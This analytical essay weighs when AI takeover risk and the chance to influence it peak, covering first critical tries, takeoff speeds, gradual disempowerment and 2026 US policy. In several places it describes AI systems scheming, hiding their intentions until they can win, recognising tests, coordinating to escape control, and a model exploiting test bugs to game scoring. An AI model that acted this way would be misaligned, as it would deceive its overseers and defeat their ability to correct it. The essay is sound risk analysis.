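This argument assumes an AI that has goals in conflict with people's, plans over long periods and can hide both. Today's models often misbehave openly, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it exploited bugs in METR's tests. A system that was waiting for the right moment would have hidden this. But the behavior of today's models can't show what models that are good at hiding would do.

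### First critical tries

Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" to mean the first time an AI is in a position where its misbehaviour could not be undone. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what makes a try critical. In the broadest sense, a critical try is any action that relies on an assumption that would be disastrous if false. Drinking from a new bottle of water qualifies, because the drinker assumes it contains no poison and couldn't learn from being wrong.

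A critical try, where failure can't be undone, is frightening only if there is a serious chance of failure and no way to reduce it enough by practising where mistakes are survivable. People drink a glass of water, even though poison in it could kill them, because poison is so unlikely. People landed on the Moon at the first attempt after a great deal of such practice. The special worry about AI is that a system might recognise practice and behave differently during it. Even then, success might not require a brilliant solution, since the usual training methods might not produce AIs that scheme.

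Carlsmith ties the idea to decisive strategic advantage, here meaning the ability to disempower all of humanity, and describes four forms of it. They leave different amounts of room to learn from earlier failures:

| Form of advantage | What AIs would be able to do | Room to learn first |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs. | Only from weaker AIs that try too early, or from tests |
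| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over by working together, and is able to do so. | Some, if people catch smaller groups cooperating |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs could disempower people by seeking power separately within a short period. | Little, unless people contain the first cases quickly |
| Long-term correlation | The same could happen over a long period. | The most, because people have time to correct each case |

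The two correlated forms differ in timing. If one AI escapes human control six months before another, people may have dealt with the first by the time the second escapes, but if the escapes are only a few days apart, people face both at once. This could happen without the AIs communicating, for example if a war gave many of them the same opportunity or if one attempt prompted others to join in.

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI from ever having a unilateral advantage, and should try to. But protecting networks against one superhuman hacker may require other superhuman systems. The more people depend on those systems, the closer the AIs as a group come to a coordination advantage. Preventing AIs from communicating would help prevent coordination, but wouldn't stop many AIs from separately making the same choice.

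One critic objects to calling the alignment of an AI strong enough to take over a *first* try. General AI systems already exist and are too weak to take over, and by the time one is strong enough, developers will have tried many times to align such systems. The critic argues that the system that disempowers humanity is better described as the last try, and that it might not be humanity's own, since earlier AIs would have helped to build it.

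The objection is right that experience accumulates, but an attempt is the "last try" only if it fails. If it succeeds, somebody builds a stronger system and the risk returns. People would face a series of tries, any of which could be the last. Suppose ten successive systems could each take over, and each has a 5% chance of being misaligned enough to do so. The total risk is about 40%. If developers learn enough from each success to halve the risk for the next system, the total falls to about 10%, and half of that comes from the first system. The first try is still important in this example because nobody has yet learned from a system that strong.

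### Before and after

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recast the first critical try as a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, argues that developers have to align AI before the gap and rely on that alignment after it, when they can't test it thoroughly.

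The supplement compares this to deciding whether a colleague called Bob would be a safe dictator. Making him the pretend dictator of a town is a bad test, because Bob knows the townspeople can still remove him. Researchers could try to make an AI believe it had a real chance to take over, but they would need a theory of how its mind works to know that the deception had succeeded. That theory would be untested on a superintelligence.

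Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, replied in *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* (2025) that the book treats a continuum as two separate states. He argues that companies would deploy a long series of Bobs as interns, managers, mayors and governors, each with real power, rather than move Bob straight from a mock town to a real country. Barak finds it very unlikely that every one of them would hide its intentions perfectly while being imperfect at everything else, as the book's story requires. He expects misaligned AIs to cause increasingly large, visible failures long before one could kill everyone. People would therefore have many attempts at solving the problem, although he adds that these could all fail.

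Barak also doubts that an alignment method would work one day and fail completely after a single short training run, as in the book's scenario. If superintelligence needed an entirely new kind of AI, lessons from current systems might not carry over, but he would then expect superintelligence to take longer. A reader replied that there may be several routes to superintelligence at once, including new methods that build on current systems and could appear at any time.

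Yudkowsky answered that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them". This is true, but it leaves open how hard the generalisation is, because two situations can differ without differing in ways that matter. In another exchange that year, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

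Shlegeris distinguished the capability level at which AIs start to plot against people from the level at which they could succeed. If plotting starts much earlier, researchers can study it in weak systems and test remedies. People will instead have very capable AIs that aren't plotting and can help if it starts much later. The worst case is that AIs reach both levels at about the same time, which is more likely if progress is rapid.

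Ryan Greenblatt added a complication that makes the first of these cases less reassuring. If AIs can reliably hide their intentions above some capability level but can't take over until a much higher one, researchers can study only schemers that are bad at hiding, and what they learn has to work on schemers that are much better at it. AIs slightly below the level of reliable hiding would be the most informative, but researchers would often fail to notice that they were scheming. Researchers might also be unable to tell whether a remedy had stopped the scheming or only made the AIs better at hiding it.

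Yudkowsky illustrated why success before the line might not last. Suppose 24 things change between the safe situation and the deadly one. Twelve show up early by themselves, and researchers foresee six more. The remaining six surprise them, and a third of their solutions fail as a result. He concludes that everyone dies. Shlegeris and others asked why so many things would change at once if progress were gradual. Another objection was that the solutions could back each other up. If six safeguards each have an independent two-thirds chance of working, they succeed about 9% of the time when all six are needed and more than 99.8% of the time when any one is enough. The second figure may be too high because it assumes the safeguards fail independently, whereas a capable AI would look for a flaw that all six share.

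A commenter on Barak's post tried to describe how an AI could cross the line in small steps. In the example, the AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try when the estimate reaches 23%, so nothing happens for 22 days. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. If the company contains the attempt, it can study what happened. But it has taken an 18% risk of catastrophe, and it still has to find out how to make an AI that wouldn't act on day 23.

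Barak replied that there would be many companies and many copies of each AI, so some attempts would come early enough to be caught. One of his co-authors on a study of scheming was less hopeful. He or she argued that as models get better at recognising tests and companies train away the misbehaviour they see, the observed rate will fall to zero, which will look like progress whether or not the underlying problem is gone.

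The dispute is therefore about how many informative failures will come before the first irreversible one. Kokotajlo agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous, but expected it to be too fast for one AI to take over its company's data centre, cause trouble and get caught before another succeeded outright. He said that if he expected several such incidents, he would agree that people had several opportunities to learn. Barak's position requires failures like these, not just more of the small ones that companies patch today.

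### A modest lead that becomes decisive

The sharp line can also be the point at which one project's lead over its rivals becomes decisive. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a project could gain such a lead even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance at 30% or more. He suggested that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, 30 years of progress would take between three years and about four months, and technology companies sometimes have leads of that length.

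No country got 30 years ahead of the others during the Industrial Revolution, partly because secrets leaked. Kokotajlo argued that leaks wouldn't speed up as much as research, because people would still be spying on other people in much the same institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build a bomb. A project that kept its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones could pull further ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined.

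Christiano replied that a secretive project would have to trade to keep up, since it needs chips, energy and other companies' private technology. In a fast-growing economy, a company that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with its competitors that sold their products. Kokotajlo granted much of this but suggested that a government could tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project. Others noted that a company can sell access to its AI without revealing how it works. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and recommended against including the original essay in a review of the year's best work.

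Despite these objections, acceleration still makes a given lead worth more, although this doesn't show that anyone will get the lead required. A six-month lead would be worth 30 years of progress at the old pace only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

### Many systems that are each slightly untrustworthy

Matthew Barnett has argued that continuous progress lets people deal with bad systems as they appear, because no new AI would be stronger than everything before it, including the AIs that monitor it. A misaligned AI would therefore look more like a bad product launch than a world takeover. A comment under his post describes how people could fail to deal with such systems even if everybody knew they were misaligned.

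Suppose developers can build superhuman AIs but don't know how to make them fully trustworthy. No single AI can beat humanity, so each mostly follows instructions and earns its owner a lot of money. Every company has a reason to deploy more of them, since it keeps the profit while everyone shares the small extra risk, and no single deployment looks like a critical decision. At some point the combined power of the untrustworthy AIs exceeds that of people and the AIs they can trust, and control passes to the untrustworthy AIs through a cascade of failures.

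In an invented example, people and trustworthy AIs have a fixed 100 units of power, while the power of untrustworthy AIs doubles every six months. The untrustworthy AIs would go from 10% of all power to half in about 19 months. In the last six of those months, their share would rise from a third to a half, and people would add as much untrustworthy AI power as in all the years before.

Barnett replied that some AIs would defect too early and fail, and that people would learn from those failures. Another commenter doubted that AIs with no chance of winning would defect, and thought they might instead try to make future systems like themselves. A reliable test for misalignment would largely solve the problem, because developers could use it throughout training. Without one, developers may keep patching a system until it passes their tests for the wrong reasons. This version of the argument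 doesn't require a fast takeoff, but it assumes that the AIs' goals are similar enough for their power to add up. If they would rather fight each other or side with people, their combined power matters much less.

### How wide the line is and how fast AI crosses it

The line at which AI becomes dangerous is always a range of capability, from the level at which AIs might just succeed against people to the level at which they almost certainly would. Dividing the width of this range by the speed of progress gives the time available, as in the earlier formula for the window. But companies release separate models rather than a continuous stream of slightly better ones, so a single release can skip a narrow range even when the overall trend is smooth.

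Suppose a company produces a better model every four months. The expected number of models that land on the line depends on both width and speed, measured here in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Width of the line | At 14 points a year | At 140 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 26 days, 0.2 models | 2.6 days, 0.02 models |
| 5 points | 4.3 months, 1.1 models | 13 days, 0.1 models |
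| 14 points | 1 year, 3 models | 37 days, 0.3 models |
| 42 points | 3 years, 9 models | 3.6 months, 0.9 models |

The recent pace is about fourteen points a year. Barak's view that there will be many chances is plausible in the lower left of the table, and Yudkowsky's view that there will be only one is plausible in the upper right. At the faster pace, the company could release models more often, so more of them would fall on the line, but it would have less time to study each one.

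Nobody has measured how much capability growth separates a low chance of a successful AI takeover from a high one. As a rough comparison, scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a hard benchmark, rose from 10% to 90% over about 12 points. If taking over required five separate abilities that each rose along the same curve, the chance of having all five would go from 10% to 90% over about 9 points, or roughly eight months at the recent pace. This estimate covers only whether an AI would succeed if it tried. If AIs hide their intentions until they expect to win, people might see nothing wrong for most of those eight months.

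The line can also move as defences improve. Barak argues that a society using AI becomes better at defending itself and at controlling AI. If defences improve by 10 points a year while the strongest AI improves by 14, the AI gains on them by only 4 points a year, and a 9-point line takes more than two years to cross. Defences can keep up this way only if the AIs used for defence are trustworthy and defenders get them about as early as anyone else does.

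## The case that the important decisions are spread over many years

AI could eventually become dangerous even if the important decisions aren't concentrated shortly beforehand. Most of the problems may appear early in weaker AI systems, companies and governments may adopt AI slowly, people may lose control gradually rather than at one decisive moment, and each field may face its hardest choices at a different time. These are separate reasons to expect the decisions to be spread out, so an objection to one doesn't refute the others.

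### Problems that show up early

Matthew Barnett compares two ways of keeping AI from turning on its users. People could be so cautious that no system ever lies about its intentions, or they could watch systems in use and shut down any that pursue something their developers didn't intend. Extreme caution is necessary if one AI might suddenly leap far ahead of everything people could use against it. If progress is continuous, Barnett thinks people can mostly rely on catching problems in use, and should save their early effort for questions that nobody can solve as they come up. He adds that he isn't endorsing this as a standard of safety.

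In 2022 Buck Shlegeris also argued that the pace of AI development would affect who did the safety work. If AI became dangerous suddenly, the risk would never look much more obvious than it already did, and the few people who were already worried would have to do most of the research. If AI became a huge industry first, parts of the alignment problem would appear as ordinary product faults, and companies would put many people to work on them. His example was using current AI systems to help judge the answers of new ones. Researchers had proposed this as a safety method, but he came to think engineers would obviously try the simple version anyway. As he expected, companies now routinely use models to grade and monitor other models. He concluded that worried researchers should look for the gaps that the much larger group of people at these companies would leave.

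Early fixes may not carry over to stronger systems, though. One reader of Shlegeris's argument imagined an engineer who adds 1,001 patches to a self-driving car in a simulator until it behaves well most of the time. A patch that makes the car look at street signs more often is useless for any other system, and an industry close to human-level AI might be full of work like this. Another reader expected companies to fix the visible problems and leave the rest. If Facebook's news feed is designed to maximize clicks, users dislike it and the company has a reason to change it. But nobody pushes the company to fix a harm they haven't noticed or traced to the feed. Shlegeris replied that people would notice even slight misalignment in systems they used a lot, and that small disasters would make the danger clearer.

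Noticing a problem early also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Researchers had known for years that AI systems exploit flaws in how they are scored, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still did so often in METR's tests. Some problems also need more time than a gradual takeoff provides, for example if the necessary research takes eleven years and the takeoff lasts ten.

A gradual danger also lacks an obvious moment for a thorough review. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, checked whether their collider could cause a catastrophe. In both cases, the physicists knew when the dangerous step would come. AI companies test their major models before release, but if each model seems only slightly riskier than the last, no single review is likely to stop the series.

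### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry. They describe four stages between an invention and its full effect: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Language models, for example, led to AI code editors, which let people without training make simple apps. The last stage might be software tailored to each person. Every stage takes time, and better AI doesn't necessarily shorten the later ones. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

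The argument that important decisions are spread over many years is the most direct challenge to a distinct crunch time, because it doesn't depend on AI capability improving slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. The long path from capability to effect gives individuals, organisations and governments many chances to influence the outcome. They expect slow, gradual effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so they don't think a breakthrough would be evidence against their view or a disappointing model evidence for it.

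Their figures show that use of AI can lag far behind access to it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Nearly a year after reasoning models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

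Those figures are old, and AI use has grown a lot since, but its economic effects were still modest in late 2026. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Even that is far from mass unemployment, so Narayanan and Kapoor have been right about the economy so far.

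Scott Alexander accepts that adoption is slow but doesn't think this will delay the danger as much. He compares AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. In Astral Codex Ten, he estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them, giving a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. But his median for reaching AI that is smarter than the top human geniuses is only four years from the same starting point. He therefore expects laboratories to have superhuman AI before the rest of the economy has finished adopting human-level AI. AI could then speed up its own adoption by doing the work of a client's IT department and training the client's staff.

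AI companies can use a new model for their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for customers to adopt it. OpenAI's coding AIs spread through its own research far faster than chatbots have spread through hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI itself, and better technical design can't remove them. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. If they are wrong, they say, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that their account of how people and AI will divide up work excludes "superintelligent" AI, a concept they consider incoherent as usually described.

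Attackers don't have to wait either, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They base their case about misuse on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They would pay experts to find software flaws, help schools and hospitals test their defences, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Restricting the most capable models, by contrast, relies on a single point of control and gains only a few months, because freely available models are not far behind.

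Resilience would spread the important decisions across thousands of organisations. As a precedent, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools are free for anyone to use and became a core part of defence. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a bad period when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Their argument for resilience also conflicts with their argument that adoption is slow, since organisations that are slow to adopt new technology will be slow to adopt new defences, while attackers move at once.

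AI might also be able to influence people before they adopt it widely. Alexander thinks superhuman persuasion is the easiest way for AI to reach the point of no return. But Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

Their prediction about forecasting is easier to check. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025. The tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the best people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, but it is also consistent with AI being about to overtake the professionals.

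Alexander's estimates still leave a 50% chance that people will have more than a decade after AGI in which to change course. He gives a 25% chance that the point of no return comes within three years of AGI, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty.

### Losing control without a decisive moment

Some people who expect humans to lose control of AI don't expect a takeover at any particular moment. The first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He rejects the usual picture of a hostile AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they can't. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the result as AI pushing measurable goals well past the point where they match what people want. For example, a police force could reduce reported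 crime without making anyone safer.

People might notice this happening and still be unable to stop it. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which very few people understand the most important fields. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, he says that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes because nearly everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AIs, would oppose it.

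*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar process in more detail. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought. The paper suggests that the second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

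Workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, most people lose that income. Firms that insist on human oversight also lose business to firms that don't. The change can begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone, because people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. Output could grow quickly throughout, and wages might rise at first and collapse only later, so people would see little warning in the usual economic figures.

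Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. This gives people bargaining power even in dictatorships, where security forces can refuse orders. A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens and has less reason to listen to them, and taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. AI could also take over policing and surveillance, and predict protests early enough to prevent them. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain what they meant.

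Culture has always needed people to carry it, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AIs write, select and pass on most ideas, an ideology could keep spreading while destroying its human followers. AI could also produce addictive entertainment or extreme political beliefs faster than societies learn to resist them.

Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income to replace their wages. People then depend for money on a government that no longer needs their taxes. All of this can happen if companies, officials and consumers just keep choosing what works best for them at the time. It doesn't require any AI to seek power or anyone to make one momentous decision.

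This is the slow decline, one of the possible ways for decisions to be spread over time. Suppose equally important decisions arise every year for twenty years, but people's influence over them falls by 10% a year. The first year would hold about 11% of the total weight and the last about 1.5%, with no peak in between. A feedback loop might not reduce people's influence so steadily, though. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether there are tipping points beyond which people couldn't recover their influence. If there are, the years just before one would be unusually important, even if nobody recognised this at the time.

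The process could also be quicker than "gradual" suggests. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that it is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and may last no more than a handful of years. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that humanity cedes control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Christiano, replying to comments on *What failure looks like*, agreed that the period he had described "could be pretty brief". He guessed that a takeover by robots might come only about a year after things went wrong.

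### Would people lose control this way?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the convincing versions of their story either assume misaligned AI or end with a small group of people holding power. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and data centres, and could tax whatever the AIs earned. Their spending would influence culture, because AIs would have to produce what people wanted to buy. The leaders of a few countries and companies, advised by truthful AIs, would have a strong reason to cooperate before competition ruined them all. The essay estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

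The argument from ownership is weaker than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. Someone defending Kulveit and colleagues pointed out that an AI can do what its developers want without serving everybody else, so being "aligned" in the ordinary sense isn't enough to prevent the process. But the objection about leaders is strong, because it is hard to see why people with truthful advisers and control over the most powerful AI would let themselves lose everything. If they kept control, the important decisions might still be spread over many years, but only a few people would make them.

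*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that people could respond as the problem developed, with far better evidence than they have today and help from AI. This extends Barnett's argument from single systems to whole societies, but it assumes that people keep enough power to act on what they learn. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence to weaken the institutions they would use to correct it.

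The intermediate stage may not last long. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's essay, thought that people with fairly trustworthy AI would quickly use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do this would go on to lose nearly everything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise predicts that millions of AIs working on alignment will either solve the problem or be too untrustworthy to help. On this view, a decades-long drift is unlikely because the outcome would be clearly good or clearly bad before then.

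Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance, since they include many feedback loops that make the danger worse and none that hold it back. Jedlička expects conflict, and thinks that the belief that transformative AI is coming could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives, just as a bank can fail because customers who fear it will go bankrupt all withdraw their money. Such resistance makes permanent disempowerment less likely, but it also weakens the case for spread-out decisions, because AI could improve smoothly for years while the public reaction and the resulting laws arrived all at once.

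### Different peaks in different fields

Important decisions could be spread over many years even if every field has its own crunch time. Suppose that law, AI research, chip-making and diplomacy each account for a quarter of the total weight of important decisions over ten years, and that each field has 60% of its weight in one year and the rest spread evenly over the other nine. If the busy years coincide, that year holds 60% of the total. If they all differ, each busy year holds about 18%, less than twice the average of 10%. A person working in any one of these fields would still face one year with more than 13 times the weight of any other year in that field.

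If the important decisions are spread over many years, nobody could usefully announce that crunch time had begun for everyone. People who can move between fields might have several chances to help, but someone waiting for a general signal could miss all of them.

Important decisions can still cluster, because events in one field set off decisions in others. Within a single month, a new model can force a company to decide whether to release it, a regulator whether to allow its export, and a bank whether to strengthen its defences. Faster progress would make this more common, except in legislatures and courts, which largely follow their own schedules.

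### What governments did in 2026

The US government's main AI decisions in 2026 are a small test of these ideas. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the June decisions, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) covers the chip rule.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
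|---|---|---|
| June | An executive order called for a voluntary framework for testing top AI models. | The government could get access to models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. | Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models until 1 July. |
| 19 November | A new rule on advanced AI chips took effect. | Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies need licences for the chips they use. |

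Three decisions scattered at random over a year would put at least two in the same month about 24% of the time, so the two decisions in June are weak evidence of a peak. The causes of the decisions are better evidence. The export controls came three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which suggests that the government was reacting to a model. If governments usually respond to new models this way, their decisions will come closer together as progress speeds up, but the chip rule wasn't tied to any one model.

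It's also hard to say how much each decision mattered. The withdrawn models were back within 19 days, so the withdrawal may matter mainly as a precedent. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, despite the wording of the executive order. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) shows how little outsiders could find out about it, which makes it hard for them to influence. The chip rule could have a larger direct effect. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), reports that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in overseas data centres.

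All three decisions came from the executive branch. Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls in early December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. A lawyer who handled export licences had already been through a crunch time in 2026, but a member of Congress may still have had the main decision to make.

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written in May, helps explain the pattern. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on expected harm, restricts people who wouldn't cause that harm, and bypasses the normal political process. They regarded the order on testing, then only a rumour, as fairly mild. Forcing a company to withdraw its models is closer to what they call extraordinary. They argue that such actions tempt governments because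 ordinary lawmaking has become so slow. If so, weak institutions could cause the government's decisions to bunch together even if AI improved steadily.

The year fits a series of peaks better than a plateau, because several decisions came close together in June and another important one followed in November. But it could equally be the start of one much larger peak, especially as AI companies also paused some of their own work that autumn. One year is too short to tell which it is. If there is a series of peaks, 2027 and 2028 would have quieter periods between bursts of decisions. In a single large peak, decisions would become more numerous and more important until few were left that people could influence.

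### Gradual but soon

Someone can expect gradual progress and still think that little time is left. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026), Christiano, who made the best-known case for slow takeoff, told a Toronto audience that month that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". That timeline fits his definition of slow takeoff, which allows the whole process to take only a few years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is close to his 2019 concern about goals that are easy to measure.

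If an AI takeover ended human influence in three years, the decisions before it could be spread evenly over those years and still be highly concentrated relative to a career. Someone planning for the next thirty years would find all of them in the first three, at ten times the average rate. Gradual progress is therefore a reason to expect a long series of useful decisions only if there is a separate reason to expect that progress to take many years. Slow adoption is one such reason, but it applies least to the companies building the most capable AI.

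## Whether influence peaks when risk does

The chance to affect the outcome need not be greatest when the danger is greatest, though people who expect a crunch time usually assume it is. The likelihood of a catastrophe in a given month is separate from the difference that extra effort in that month would make to the final outcome, and the two can peak decades apart. A smoker, for example, is most likely to die of the habit in old age but gains most by quitting young.

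Leverage depends on two things that tend to move in opposite directions. Let *u(t)* be how useful a given amount of work is, which grows as people get better knowledge and tools, and let *o(t)* be the share of the important decisions that are still open. Then

$$L(t) = u(t)\,o(t)$$

If the usefulness of work doubles in a year while a third of the open decisions close, leverage rises by a third, but if two-thirds close, it falls by a third.

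### Too late before any takeover

In 2020 Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that people planning careers around AI were watching for the wrong date. What matters to them is the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, and it could come years before AI controls anything. He gives three examples:

- A superhuman AI is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The takeover itself may take several more years.
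- Fairly weak AIs have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. AI capability is improving much faster than safety methods.
- AI is very good at persuasion but not much else. Powerful factions use it so effectively that people worried about AI risk can't get companies or governments to listen.

The best time to act differs between these cases. In the second, people would wish they had built a political movement earlier, when opposition was weaker. In the third, they would have had to act before AI was good at anything except persuasion. Kokotajlo also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who similarly argues that the effects of climate change come so late that people should focus on when they can still act, not on when the harm occurs.

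In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo adds that a company or government that dismisses the risk could use its own AI to win the argument. He defines the "crucial period" as the time leading up to the first major potential point of no return. That period could end long before the risk of catastrophe peaks.

### A date or a long decline

One critic objected that a point of no return, unlike a takeover, isn't an event in the world, because it depends on what people are able to do. The critic gave the example of someone trying to catch a 1 kg ball falling from rest in a net. A net that can stop a momentum of 20 kg·m/s works for about the first two seconds of the fall, and a net twice as strong works for about four, so the moment when it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on the net. The critic also thought that people had been losing influence over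 AI for decades, including when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work to focus on alignment in 1960 and when OpenAI launched.

Kokotajlo replied that he had meant the point of no return for a particular group, measured against the influence it has now, so earlier losses don't count. He had also written that the point would probably be an extended period of gradually losing influence rather than a single day.

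The critic is right that people with different powers have different points of no return. A graduate student's may come years before a president's. But a single date can still be a good approximation for a group if most of its influence disappears in much less time than its plans cover. If influence falls by 10% a year, it takes about 21 years to go from 90% of today's level to 10%, and no date in that period stands out. If the same fall takes three months, a single date is accurate enough for anyone choosing a career.

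A gradual process can also end in a sharp threshold. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon of groups that make decisions with AI. The model tracks how many humans and how many AIs belong to the coalitions that can settle a decision. Boudreaux says people might lose control with no "clear, dramatic moment" and then be unable to regain it. He reasons that the AIs would have to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be very costly.

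Suppose a committee of nine decides by majority vote and replaces one human member with an AI each year. The humans' share of the seats falls steadily, but they can outvote the AIs until the fifth replacement, when they permanently lose their majority. The critic's steady decline and Kokotajlo's point of no return would both accurately describe this committee. The threshold would be much harder to find if AIs gained control by choosing which options the humans see, which Boudreaux calls agenda control.

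The AI researcher Stuart Russell has described an even earlier transition, which comes when the time left before people lose control is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem (quoted in Gardels, *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*). Most of the people Russell talks to think this has already happened. But people could still reverse it, so it isn't a point of no return. If a solution needs ten years and only five are left, delaying dangerous AI by five years would be enough. Kokotajlo evidently thinks there is still time to act, since he and five co-authors proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

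### What changes near the end

The main reason to expect work to have more influence close to the time of a risk is that people will know more by then. In his 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord calls the lack of such knowledge nearsightedness. Research done far in advance may address the wrong risk, use poor tools or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

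Ord also lists reasons to act early. Recruiting people, improving their skills and correcting a mistaken strategy all bring benefits for longer if done sooner, and an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end doesn't help much. Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. With much less time left, early efforts have fewer years to produce benefits, but it is easier to foresee which research will be useful.

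Stein-Perlman's list in *Slowing AI* includes stronger models, a more crowded field, greater awareness of the risk among governments and companies, and perhaps new opportunities to act. A researcher with a good proposal would find a more receptive audience, but would compete with many more people for its attention.

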